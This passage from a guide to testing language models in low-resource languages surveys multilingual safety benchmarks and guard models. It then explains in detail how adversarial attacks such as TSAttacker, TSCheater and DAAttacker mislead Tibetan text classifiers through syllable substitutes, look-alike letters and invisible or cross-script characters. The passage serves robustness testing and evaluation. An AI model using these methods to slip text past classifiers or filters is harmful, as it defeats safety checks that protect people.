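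The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues is the closest to what someone testing a low-resource language needs. They searched three databases of research papers, combining terms for language models, safety and languages, and found about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and a program that checked dates and keywords reduced these to 242. Claude Sonnet, a chat model made by Anthropic, then assessed each paper separately from its title, abstract and publication details, and kept 70. The reviewers kept 50 of those.

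The reviewers checked Claude's exclusions and found nothing useful among them. But that check concerned only 172 papers, and the keyword program had already removed more than a thousand. The search terms also named only four languages (Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic), and the reviewers accepted only papers written in English.

They conclude that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages in other multilingual regions, and list three. LSR measures how refusal worsens in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. UbuntuGuard tests models against written safety policies. Uhura covers scientific questions and truthfulness, so it's of little use for measuring refusal. They list at least five benchmarks for Southeast Asia. The contrast with South Asia is less obvious because they name only two benchmarks there, but one of them, IndicJR, covers 12 languages.

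A count by region also leaves out multilingual tests. MultiJail, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare commercial models, includes Swahili but isn't among the review's three African benchmarks. Someone looking for a test of refusal in Swahili would miss it if they read only that part of the review.

Guard models are also unevenly spread across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard for Southeast Asian languages, LionGuard 2 for Singapore, and CultureGuard for nine languages including Hindi and Thai, but none built specifically for an African language. A guard model made for English is a poor substitute. On a benchmark of harmful prompts in Southeast Asian languages, SEALGuard's defence success rate was 48% better than that of LlamaGuard, which was trained mostly on English.

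### Research on attacks

Research on attacks covers even fewer languages. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing models. English appeared in 97% of them. Together the papers covered 22 languages, but 16 of these appeared in only one paper each, and those 16 came from just four papers. One of the four supplied nine languages, including Swahili and Urdu, because it used a large multilingual dataset.

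Lent and colleagues count only one of the 80 papers as work on a truly low-resource language, the 2023 study that introduced TSAttacker for Tibetan. The count depends on the definition of "low-resource". Swahili qualifies by its share of Common Crawl, but including it would add only one paper, which covered Swahili among many other languages.

A tester may not be able to run a published attack. Of the 80 papers, 36% had no usable code because the researchers released none, the link was broken or the repository was empty. An inventory should record whether the files open and what licence they carry. The licence for the Tibetan exam described below, for example, rules out commercial use.

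### Attack software

TextAttack and OpenAttack, the two general-purpose programs for attacking text classifiers, offer little for low-resource languages. Cao and colleagues describe both as supporting English and Chinese, but TextAttack's documentation now also lists ready-made attacks for French and Spanish, and includes tutorials for attacking French and Chinese models. OpenAttack's documentation still lists only English and Chinese. Two more specialised programs, SeqAttack for models that find names in text and RobustQA for question answering, support only English.

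OpenAttack's developers claim that its design allows "quick support for more languages", but the speed depends on which tools and resources a language already has. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi adapted English attack methods to Chinese, and got high-quality adversarial texts once they combined the methods with suitable text segmentation (dividing sentences into words) and linguistic constraints on the changes. Chinese already had tools for much of this. In a language with no word segmenter or list of synonyms, a tester would have to build those first, and OpenAttack would save only the remaining work, such as querying the victim model and recording the results.

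### What developers report

A model's developer may already have tested the language. Developers often publish a system report, or system card, when they release a model, and it may include safety results. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 models with such a report and found multilingual safety work in only five. Their count, published in May 2025, doesn't cover models released since then, so a tester should read the current report for the particular model.

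The most useful report would name every language tested and give separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in each. An average over many languages can hide a failure in one. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests in nine languages and 30% in a tenth, the average would be 88.5%, close to the rate Aziz and colleagues found in high-resource languages alone.

### What a search can miss

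A test's absence from a review is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. *TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a Tibetan benchmark with 11,435 safety questions. Lemofouet and colleagues don't list it in their review, although they describe a Tibetan training dataset. It may be missing because they required safety to be a paper's main subject, and half of TLUE is a general-knowledge exam.

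A review limited to English-language papers could easily miss the Tibetan sentiment dataset, because its paper appeared in the *Journal of Chinese Information Processing*. A tester should therefore search in the language itself and in the languages in which local universities publish. The language lists of large multilingual datasets are also worth checking. Krasnodębska and colleagues have put the data from their review in an online dashboard, which makes checking safety datasets faster.

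### The inventory for Tibetan

Tibetan has more than seven million speakers and is unusually well supplied for a low-resource language, at least for testing classifiers.

| Resource | What exists for Tibetan |
|---|---|
| Labelled datasets | TNCC-title (news topics) and TU_SA (sentiment) |
| Models | Tibetan-BERT and three sizes of CINO |
| Attack software | TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater |
| Perturbed-text benchmark | AdvTS |
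| Harmful-request test | None in TLUE, whose safety questions are multiple-choice |
| Guard model | None described by Lemofouet and colleagues |

TNCC-title consists of 9,276 news titles in 12 classes. TU_SA has 10,000 sentences, half positive and half negative, which its makers translated from two public Chinese datasets and then proofread. These datasets are enough to fine-tune classifiers and measure clean accuracy on two tasks. They don't measure how a classifier handles medical or legal text, and TU_SA's Tibetan is translated, so it may differ from what people write when they are pleased or annoyed.

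Tibetan-BERT is a model trained only for Tibetan, while CINO covers several minority languages of China. A tester can generate adversarial texts against one of these separately developed models and try them on the other, as Cao and colleagues did for AdvTS. They have also released 12 fine-tuned victim models, so others don't have to fine-tune their own. However, the same research group developed all three attacks and the benchmark, so if it misjudged which changes Tibetan readers accept, the error could affect all four.

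For chat models, the main resource is TLUE, which has two parts translated from Chinese benchmarks. Ti-MMLU has 11,528 multiple-choice questions in 67 subjects, and Ti-SafetyBench has 11,435 in seven safety categories, such as physical health, privacy and illegal activities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the first translation. Two Tibetan language specialists and five annotators then corrected it, and subject experts checked the legal, medical and scientific questions.

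Gao and colleagues scored 13 models in two ways. For the direct score, they counted only clear choices of the right option. For the lenient score, they also considered answers that discussed several options, and inferred the model's choice from the options that remained. The table gives the direct score followed by the lenient one for eight of the models.

| Model | Ti-MMLU | Ti-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
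| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.0% / 35.6% | 50.5% / 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.1% / 31.0% | 43.7% / 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5% / 32.2% | 37.4% / 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 25.1% / 25.3% | 43.5% / 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.7% / 27.5% | 24.3% / 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% / 17.5% | 31.1% / 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% / 16.5% | 21.2% / 34.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1% / 3.4% | 9.4% / 11.6% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 36.7% |

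Gao and colleagues conclude that most models perform below chance. On the exam, eight of the 13 did so even on the lenient count. On the safety questions, seven did, a bare majority. Scores far below chance need a different interpretation from scores near it. A model that understood nothing but always picked an option would get about 25% on the exam, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2.1% must come mostly from answers that weren't valid choices. If its valid answers were guesses, it gave them on only about 8% of the questions. The benchmark's makers therefore also measure the response rate and the accuracy on valid answers alone.

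The scoring rule makes a large difference to some models' scores. On the safety questions, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons through the options before it answers, is 12 points below chance on the direct count and 10 points above it on the lenient count. Chance ranges from 26.0% to 49.9% across the seven safety categories, presumably because the number of options varies, so 45% could be a good score in one category and worse than guessing in another.

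Claude may lead partly because it produced the first draft of the Tibetan questions and might handle its own phrasing more easily. The annotators' corrections should have reduced any such advantage, but measuring it would require a second translation from another program. None of the 13 models is newer than early 2025, so the scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

A model's Chinese scores are a poor predictor of its Tibetan scores. Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.7% on a Chinese exam but 16.5% on Ti-MMLU, the exam's Tibetan translation. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower than Qwen in Chinese but higher in Tibetan, at 23.8%. Both Tibetan scores are below chance, so the reversal probably reflects how often each model gave a valid answer more than its knowledge.

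The exam's content limits what it can show about Tibetan as people use it. Fifteen of its 67 subjects are specific to China, including the Chinese civil service exam and Chinese food culture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has little on Tibetan folklore and customs. The exam is still useful as a first check on comprehension. If a model seldom gives a valid answer to an exam question in Tibetan, its answers to harmful requests in Tibetan will be hard to interpret.

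Ti-SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it can't replace a harmful-request test. A model can recognise the safe option in a list and still comply when a user asks for something harmful. Another model might refuse such requests reliably but fail the multiple-choice format. With the resources in this inventory, a tester could start a perturbation test of a Tibetan classifier straight away, but would have to write or translate the requests before running a refusal test.

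## Generating small changes that mislead a text classifier

To test a Tibetan classifier, a tester needs hundreds of altered texts, far more than anyone would want to write by hand. An attack program finds them by trial and error. It makes small substitutions in an ordinary text and queries the victim model after each one, until the label changes or there is nothing left to try. The usual procedure has five steps:

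1. Choose the victim model and the unit of text to change, such as a letter, a syllable or a word.
2. List possible substitutes for each unit in the text.
3. Put each substitute into the original text on its own, and measure how far the probability of the model's label falls. For each unit, keep the substitute that lowers it most.
4. Rank the units by how much their best substitutes are likely to help.
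5. Make the substitutions in that order and stop as soon as the label changes. If it never changes, the attack on that text has failed.

The language matters most in steps 1 and 2. The Tibetan attacks TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater use the same last three steps and differ mainly in where they get their substitutes.

### Letters, syllables and words

Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and 4 vowel letters, each with its own number in Unicode, the standard computers use to encode text. A syllable combines one to seven letters under strict spelling rules, and a word has one or more syllables. A mark called the tsheg shows where a syllable ends, so a program can use it to split text into syllables. Splitting text into words takes a segmentation tool, because no mark shows where a word ends. The Tibetan attacks use a tool called TibetSegEYE, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the altered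 texts.

Attacks on English usually change letters or whole words. In Tibetan, the syllable is a convenient compromise between the two. Changing a letter without regard to the spelling rules can produce a syllable that no Tibetan would write, while changing a word may replace several syllables at once. Cao, Qun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model*, count about 16 syllables and 64 letters in an average news title, and 28 syllables and 108 letters in an average sentence from the sentiment dataset. Changing one syllable therefore alters about 6% of an average title.

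### Three sources of substitutes

TSAttacker gets its substitutes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the contexts in which a syllable usually occurs. Syllables with similar contexts have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cao and colleagues took the Tibetan part of a public collection of embeddings for 157 languages and removed entries such as "MP3" and "PNG", which left 7,652 syllables. A syllable $s'$ counts as a possible substitute for $s$ if the cosine distance between their embeddings is small enough:

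$$d = 1 - \frac{s \cdot s'}{\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert s' \rVert} \le 0.2929$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so the limit allows angles of up to 45 degrees. Cao and colleagues also tried 30 and 60 degrees. A wider angle made the attack more effective, presumably because the program had more substitutes, but the extra ones were less similar to the originals. Even a small angle doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, since opposites such as "good" and "bad" tend to occur in the same contexts. A syllable also has the same embedding wherever it appears, although it can contribute different meanings to different words.

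TSTricker chooses replacements that suit the context, using masked language models, which learn in pretraining to fill gaps in a text. It hides a syllable or word and keeps the model's 50 most probable replacements other than the original. Tibetan-BERT predicts syllables, and TiBERT predicts words. The results should read smoothly, but they may not keep the original meaning, because the models predict only what fits the gap. For example, both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit in "the film was ___". Native speakers who read examples from TSTricker found that the syllable version had kept the meaning and the word version had changed it.

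In *TSCheater*, Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024) searched for substitutes that look like the original text. They drew 18,833 Tibetan syllables as white text on black images of equal size and used a program to compare every pair of images, about 177 million in all. The program scores similarity by the correlation between the two images' pixels, with 1 for identical images. Any syllable scoring above 0.8 and below 1 is a possible substitute. For words, the program combines look-alikes of the separate syllables and multiplies their scores, and the product must also exceed 0.8. A two-syllable substitute with scores of 0.9 and 0.85 would therefore fail, because their product is about 0.77.

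This works well for Tibetan because many consonants look alike and the vowel signs take up little of the syllable. Cao and colleagues give an example of a syllable with at least nine look-alikes, which score from 0.92 to 0.98. However, the scores depend on the font, which was Noto Serif Tibetan. All the syllables also start from the top left corner, so an extra letter at the front would push the others to the right, and the measure probably misses some pairs that a reader would confuse.

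Cao and colleagues also say that similar-looking syllables have similar meanings. That seems doubtful as a general rule, since "form" and "farm" look alike in English but mean different things. A better reason to use look-alikes is that a reader may take the altered syllable for a typing error and still understand the intended one.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | What the language must already have |
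|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | Syllables with similar embeddings | Embeddings learned from a large body of text |
| TSTricker | Predictions for a gap | Masked language models, and a segmentation tool for words |
| TSCheater | Syllables that look alike | A font and a list of syllables, and a segmentation tool for words |

For a language with very little digital text, TSCheater's requirements are the easiest to meet.

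### Deciding what to change first

If a text has several units that could change, the program should start with the ones most likely to flip the label, so that it alters as little as possible. All three attacks use the same score for this, adapted from earlier work on English. For the syllable in position $i$ it is

$$H_i = \mathrm{Softmax}(S_i) \cdot \Delta P_i^{*}$$

The first part measures how much the model relies on the original syllable. The program replaces the syllable with a marker for "unknown", giving the text $\hat{x}_i$, and records how far the probability of the model's label $y$ falls:

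$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

The softmax function turns these falls into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{Softmax}(S_i) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{S_j}}$$

The second part, $\Delta P_i^{*}$, is the largest fall that any one substitute for that syllable causes. If $x_i'$ is the text with a substitute in position $i$, then

$$\Delta P_i^{*} = \max_{x_i'} \big[ P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_i') \big]$$

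Suppose a classifier with two labels calls a three-syllable text positive with a probability of 0.90. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Syllable 1 | Syllable 2 | Syllable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" with the syllable hidden | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fall when hidden, $S$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Weight, Softmax($S$) | 0.258 | 0.426 | 0.316 |
| Probability of "positive" with the best substitute | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
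| Largest fall, $\Delta P^{*}$ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Score, $H$ | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

The program changes syllable 1 first. The probability of "positive" is now 0.60, so the label stays the same. Next it changes syllable 2 as well and queries the model again. If the probability is now 0.42, the label has become negative and the attack has succeeded without changing syllable 3. The program has to make that last query because the effects of two substitutions may not simply add up. Here, adding the separate effects would give 0.45 (0.90 minus 0.30 minus 0.15).

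Both parts of the score affect the order here. Syllable 1 comes first because it has the most damaging substitute, although the model relies on it least. Syllable 2 has a weaker substitute than syllable 3 but comes narrowly ahead because the model relies on it more. The weights differ little, however. Syllable 2 has six times the $S$ of syllable 1 but only 1.65 times the weight. Because $S$ always lies between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another. In a long text, where hiding any one syllable has little effect, the order will depend almost entirely on $\Delta P^{*}$.

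For a 16-syllable title with 50 substitutes per syllable, the search takes 816 queries, 800 to test the substitutes and 16 to hide each syllable in turn. A news document of average length in the longer Tibetan news dataset (689 syllables) would take about 35,000. Trying every combination is infeasible, because even the title has about $2 \times 10^{27}$ of them.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that choosing changes one position at a time can miss better adversarial texts and still use many queries. Their method estimates which combinations of changes are promising and samples from those. It also works when the victim model returns only a label, whereas the three Tibetan attacks need the probability as well. Guo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on six language models.

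A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe from small changes, because a better search might have found one that misled the classifier. If all the altered texts are valid, the accuracy after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy.

### How a success rate of 76% can go with an accuracy drop of 36 points

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned CINO-base, the smaller of the two CINO models in their study, to sort Tibetan news titles into 12 topics, then attacked it with TSAttacker. Its accuracy fell from 0.6731 to 0.3085, a drop of 0.3646. They report an attack success rate of 0.7605 for the same run, more than twice the drop in accuracy.

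The proportions mean that the model labelled 624 of the 927 test titles correctly before the attack and 286 after it, a net loss of 338. As in the sentiment test, the success rate also counts changes to answers that were already wrong. Cao and colleagues state in the TSTricker study that the denominator is all the test texts, so the rate corresponds to 705 changed labels.

The model misclassified 303 titles before the attack. Because there are 12 labels instead of two, changing a wrong label may only produce another wrong one. The published figures don't show how often each kind of change occurred, but they do limit the range, and the two columns below show the extremes that fit all the figures.

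| | Fewest corrections | Most corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 402 | 521 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 64 | 183 |
| Wrong answers that became a different wrong answer | 239 | 1 |
| All changed answers | 705 | 705 |
| Net loss of right answers | 338 | 338 |

TSAttacker therefore changed between 64% and 83% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. Most readers probably want this figure, but neither the accuracy drop nor the success rate gives it. The simplest remedy is to attack only the texts that the model labels correctly and count the rest as wrong both before and after the attack. No wrong answer can then become right, so the accuracy drop equals clean accuracy times the success rate.

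The corrections can also distort comparisons between models. TSTricker's syllable version lowered accuracy on sentiment by 30.8 points for Tibetan-BERT and 50.6 for CINO-large, although it changed a similar share of their answers (97.4% and 95.2%). On 1,000 texts with two labels, these figures mean that 641 of Tibetan-BERT's answers went from right to wrong and 333 from wrong to right, compared with 729 and 223 for CINO-large. Tibetan-BERT's smaller loss of accuracy makes it look much more robust, mainly because it had made more mistakes before the attack, which the attack then corrected.

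### Comparing the attacks

In the TSCheater study, Cao and colleagues compared the three attacks on eight victim models, which they made by fine-tuning Tibetan-BERT and three sizes of CINO, each once on news titles and once on sentiment. They measured the drop in accuracy and the number of single-letter edits between the original and altered texts (the edit distance). They also measured semantic similarity by comparing Tibetan-BERT embeddings, and visual similarity with the same image comparison that TSCheater uses to find substitutes. The table gives averages over the eight models.

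| Attack | Accuracy drop | Edit distance | Semantic similarity | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 28.5 points | 6.5 letters | 0.975 | 0.573 |
| TSTricker, syllables | 48.5 points | 6.1 letters | 0.967 | 0.589 |
| TSTricker, words | 47.2 points | 14.1 letters | 0.912 | 0.412 |
| TSCheater, syllables | 45.8 points | 3.0 letters | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| TSCheater, words | 46.5 points | 6.3 letters | 0.948 | 0.543 |

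Cao and colleagues' results don't quite support the claim in their summary that TSCheater outperforms the earlier attacks in effectiveness as well as in the other respects. A version of TSTricker caused the largest accuracy drop in six of the eight models, and TSCheater did so in two, both of them CINO models trained on news titles. The average drops on titles were very close, at 54.1 points for TSTricker's syllable version and 54.6 for TSCheater's word version. On sentiment, TSTricker's syllable version caused a larger average drop (42.9 points) than TSCheater's word version (38.5).

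TSCheater's syllable version makes the smallest changes. It had the shortest edit distance and the highest visual similarity in all eight models. It also had the highest semantic similarity in six, while TSAttacker scored higher in the other two, both Tibetan-BERT models.

No attack is best on every measure because each restriction on the substitutes makes them less noticeable but also leaves fewer ways to change the label. TSTricker takes 50 substitutes for every position whether or not they resemble the original, so it often finds one that works. TSCheater considers only look-alikes, which may differ from the original by a single letter. Replacing whole words increases the edit distance without reliably lowering accuracy further.

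TSCheater picks its substitutes using the same measure of visual similarity that later ranks the attacks, so it was bound to score well on that measure. The semantic similarity scores all average above 0.91, probably because most of each text is unchanged, and they may not reflect a single swap that reverses the meaning. Human annotators later accepted more texts from TSCheater than from the other two attacks combined, which is better evidence that its changes are mild.

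Edit distances can't be compared directly across the three studies because the units differ. The TSAttacker study reports an average distance of 1.6 syllables for CINO-base on news titles, while the two later studies report 5.1 letters for TSAttacker on the same model and titles. Edit distance also depends on text length. On full news documents, TSAttacker needed to change about 39 syllables to mislead the same kind of model, far more than in a title but a smaller share of the text (about 6%, compared with 11%).

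### DAAttacker, a white-box attack

TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater treat the victim model as a black box, but a tester often has the model's weights. *Tibetan Adversarial Sample Generation for Classification Tasks* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DAAttacker, which uses the weights to compute gradients. These measure how strongly the model's error responds to a slight change in each syllable's embedding, its numerical representation. DAAttacker multiplies the size of each syllable's gradient by a measure of how unusual its embedding is, and selects the four syllables with the highest products. This avoids the many queries that the black-box attacks need to find the important syllables.

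DAAttacker then tries six kinds of change: replacing a syllable with one of similar meaning, swapping two syllables, replacing a character with its neighbour on a Tibetan keyboard, and swapping, inserting or deleting letters. For each of the four syllables, it keeps the change with the best combined score for lowering the label's probability and preserving the text's set of syllables. It accepts the altered text only if the average embedding is close enough to the original's.

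Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% on several Tibetan classifiers, and larger drops in accuracy than TSAttacker caused. When each type of change was used alone, similar-meaning substitutes, swapped syllables and swapped letters were the most effective. Keyboard neighbours and inserted letters did less damage, but they imitate mistakes people make when typing Tibetan, so failures on them matter more in everyday use.

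The success rate hardly changed when they required a similarity of at least 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. They conclude that texts above this limit keep their core meaning. The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it allows an angle of 27 degrees between the two average embeddings. In a title of 16 syllables with equally long, unrelated embeddings, replacing one syllable with a completely unrelated one would turn the average by only about 20 degrees, so the text would pass.

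Swapped syllables are a bigger problem because reordering syllables changes neither their average embedding nor the set of syllables. A swap therefore gets a perfect score on both checks, even if it changes the meaning. Both checks would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical. A check that accounts for word order, or a Tibetan reader, would have to catch such cases.

### Moving the procedure to another language

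The steps that measure and rank the changes use only the victim model's output, so they work in any language. Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, ran a very similar search on 12 Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Bodo. They hid each word in turn, ranked the words by the effect on the label, and replaced one letter per word. They did have to build the list of letters to swap.

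With help from linguists, they listed letters that sound alike in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and used a program to convert the list to the other scripts. The list matches short vowels with long ones, consonants formed in the same part of the mouth, such as *k* and *kh*, with each other, and the different *s* sounds with each other. Which letters look alike depends on the script, so an expert collected look-alikes by hand for nine scripts, and several linguists reviewed them. In Gujarati, for instance, the letter *ra* looks like the digit 2.

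Even the sound-alike list affects languages differently. In most of the languages, swapping consonants did more damage than swapping vowels, but in Tamil swapping vowels did more, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to Tamil having fewer consonants. Hindi was more vulnerable than Marathi in every task, although they share a script.

For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues also replaced letters at random, swapping vowels only for vowels and consonants only for consonants. The figures below are averages across the languages for IndicBERTv2, a model for Indian languages, on sentiment classification.

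| Letters exchanged | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Look-alikes | 46.2% |
| Sound-alikes | 27.6% |
| Random letters | 19.4% |

The three other models that Ghosh and colleagues tested on sentiment showed the same order, with random letters doing the most damage. The researchers attribute this to the number of substitutes. A letter has few look-alikes, more sound-alikes, and a great many random replacements, so the program has more chances to find a random replacement that changes the label. Native speakers of Hindi and Bengali also rated the randomly altered texts as less similar to the originals, so some of the extra damage may come from invalid texts.

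If the program has more substitutes to choose from in one language than in another, the classifier for the first language will probably look less robust even if the two models are equally good. A fair comparison would set the same limit on substitutes per word in both languages, or at least report the average number available in each.

Bengali has more than 230 million speakers, but Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, count it as low-resource for this kind of test because it lacks the dictionaries of related words, paraphrase collections and testing tools that attacks in English rely on. They ran five attacks on five models and four sentiment datasets. They count an attack as successful only when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so their success rates exclude cases where the attack corrects a wrong answer.

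| Attack on Bengali classifiers | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| BAE (fills gaps with a masked language model) | 54.2% |
| TextFooler (swaps in similar words) | 32.1% |
| Translation into English and back | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase by a Bengali model | 15.3% |
| The study's own word swap | 0.2% |

BAE and TextFooler were designed for English, but such attacks can work in Bengali once the tester finds replacements for the English resources. Paraphrase and back-translation rewrite the whole sentence but produce only one version, without searching for a more damaging one. That alone could explain much of why they succeed less often.

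The word swap's low success rate is harder to explain. Like BAE, the method hides important words and has a masked language model fill the gaps, in this case XLM-RoBERTa, which covers 100 languages. Ahmed and colleagues think it needs a model trained specifically on Bengali. However, the rates in the table are for models that had trained on adversarial texts as a defence. When the researchers tried the word swap on a single Bengali model without that defence, it succeeded about 26% of the time on one dataset and 31% on another. XLM-RoBERTa may well be poor at filling the gaps, but the defence could account for most of the fall to 0.2%. Readers also can't compare the rates in the table with the Tibetan ones, which come from undefended models and use a different denominator.

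Testers also have to decide which unit of text to change in each language. Vietnamese writers put spaces between syllables rather than words, so testers face the same choice as in Tibetan. In Amharic script, each combination of consonant and vowel is a single Unicode character, so a program has to change a vowel by replacing the whole character with another from the same consonant's row.

### Characters that look the same to a reader but not to a computer

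Some changes alter a text's encoding but not its appearance. Cao and colleagues give the example of the Latin letter *x* and a Cyrillic letter that looks identical but has a different Unicode number. A tokeniser treats the two as unrelated characters, so a word with the wrong one may break into unfamiliar pieces.

*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written Hindi, uses such a substitution as one of its five attack types. In its example, a Latin *r* replaces the Devanagari letter for the same sound in the Hindi name for India. The two letters don't look much alike, so a Hindi reader would probably notice. Swapping letters works best between scripts that share many shapes, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and a list of swaps made for one pair of scripts is of little use for another.

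The effect of invisible characters also depends on the language. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep certain prefixes and endings from connecting to the rest of the word, and leaving it out is a common spelling variation. In most other languages it has no function, so a program can insert it without any visible effect.

A single language may also have more than one encoding. China's national standards define two sets of coded characters for Tibetan, a basic set and a later extension, and Chinese has simplified and traditional characters. The same word can therefore take different forms in texts from different sources, even without an attacker. A classifier trained on only one form may fail on the other.

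Failures caused by encoding changes reflect how the developer prepares the text more than how well the model handles the language. Converting every character to one standard form before tokenisation can repair many of them without retraining. Testers should therefore report encoding changes separately from changes to letters and words, and rerun the altered texts after conversion to see how many failures remain.

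## Checking that an adversarial text keeps its meaning

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that an edit defeats the purpose of an adversarial text if it changes the right answer. Changing one letter turns "The film is now worth seeing" into "The film is not worth seeing", so a classifier that switches its label from positive to negative is correct.

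Invalid texts can make a model look much weaker than it is. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack changes 400 of those answers, so accuracy seems to fall from 90% to 50%. If readers then find that the new label is correct for 300 of the 400 altered texts, the model made only 100 new errors, and its accuracy under attack is 80%. Invalid texts can also hide errors. If an edit reverses a text's meaning and the model keeps its old label, the program counts the answer as correct, although the label is now wrong.

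### The 90% figure from English

The best-known figure on invalid texts comes from *Adversarial GLUE*, in which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard English tasks to build the AdvGLUE benchmark. They concluded that around 90% of the generated texts either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. Five annotators, who had each labelled at least 85% of a training batch correctly, labelled each altered text. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four annotators agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

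However, the 90% includes many texts that no annotator saw. Programs first removed texts that didn't fool all the models used to generate them, and texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed. On sentiment classification, these filters removed about 78 of every 100 texts from word-level attacks. Annotators rejected 12 of the remaining 22, which left 10. Across the five tasks, they rejected 53% to 71% of the texts they read. A text that fools only one model may still have kept its meaning, so the 90% is better understood as the share of texts lost in building the benchmark.

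Annotators accepted 78% of the sentiment texts they read from an attack that imitates typing errors, but only 35% to 48% of those from three attacks that replace whole words.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine word-replacing attacks on English reviews with 378 participants. The participants gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original, but they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. They chose the original label for 86% of TextFooler's texts, close to the 89% for unaltered texts, but for only 55% of BAE's, little better than chance. BAE was also the most successful attack on the Bengali classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tested, and some of its lead there may come from texts whose meaning had changed.

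### The two-stage check for Tibetan

Cao and colleagues checked the texts for their Tibetan benchmark, AdvTS, in two stages. They ran TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater on classifiers made from Tibetan-BERT, and a program then kept only the altered texts that met this condition:

$$\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{text length}} \le 0.1$$

A limit of 0.1 allows six single-letter edits in a news title of average length (64 letters). The TSCheater study describes the filter as removing texts with a ratio below 0.1, but this is presumably a mistake, because it would remove the texts with the smallest changes and keep those with the largest.

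Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and scored it from 1 to 5. A text entered the benchmark only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. This left 593 texts, 345 of them news titles and 248 sentiment sentences.

Annotators use the scale to judge whether a change affects the "appearance or semantics" (meaning) of the original, and the word "or" makes scores of 5 and 1 ambiguous. A text can score 5 if an annotator sees no change in its appearance after five seconds, or finds no change in its meaning, so a look-alike syllable that forms a different word could score 5 on appearance alone. A text scores 1 if its appearance or its meaning has clearly changed a great deal. An exact synonym that looks nothing like the original fits both descriptions, so two careful annotators could give it opposite scores. In practice, the annotators may have weighed appearance and meaning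 together, since Cao and colleagues asked them to consider both.

None of the five descriptions mentions the label. Replacing one politician's name with another's in a news title changes the meaning but probably not the topic label. Changing "now" to "not" in a review reverses the label. A valid adversarial text has to keep both its meaning and its label, so annotators need a separate question for each. They could first label the altered text without seeing the original, as the AdvGLUE annotators did, and then compare the meaning of the two texts. Mixing in unaltered texts would show how often annotators disagree with the dataset's own labels.

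### How many texts each attack yielded

AdvTS kept 167 texts from TSAttacker, 49 from TSTricker and 377 from TSCheater. To judge the attacks by these counts, a tester also needs to know how many successful texts each one produced. Cao and colleagues don't report this for Tibetan-BERT in the TSCheater study, but the accuracy drops allow a rough estimate:

$$\text{share accepted} \approx \frac{\text{texts kept}}{\text{accuracy drop} \times \text{number of test texts}}$$

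TSAttacker lowered Tibetan-BERT's accuracy by 34.2 points on 927 news titles and by 15.7 points on 1,000 sentiment sentences. These drops correspond to 317 and 157 successes, or 474 in total, so the estimated share is 167 out of 474, about 35%. TSTricker and TSCheater each have a syllable version and a word version, so each method's total includes four runs instead of TSAttacker's two.

| Attack | Texts kept | Estimated successes | Estimated share accepted | Lowest possible share |
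|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 167 | 474 | 35% | 9% |
| TSTricker, both versions | 49 | 1,545 | 3% | 1% |
| TSCheater, both versions | 377 | 1,465 | 26% | 10% |

These estimates are approximate because they use the drop in accuracy in place of a count of successful attacks. The true number of changed labels may be higher than the drop, but not lower, so the true share accepted is no higher than estimated. On sentiment, TSTricker's syllable version changed about three times as many labels as estimated from its accuracy drop. The last column gives the opposite extreme, in which every attempt changed the label.

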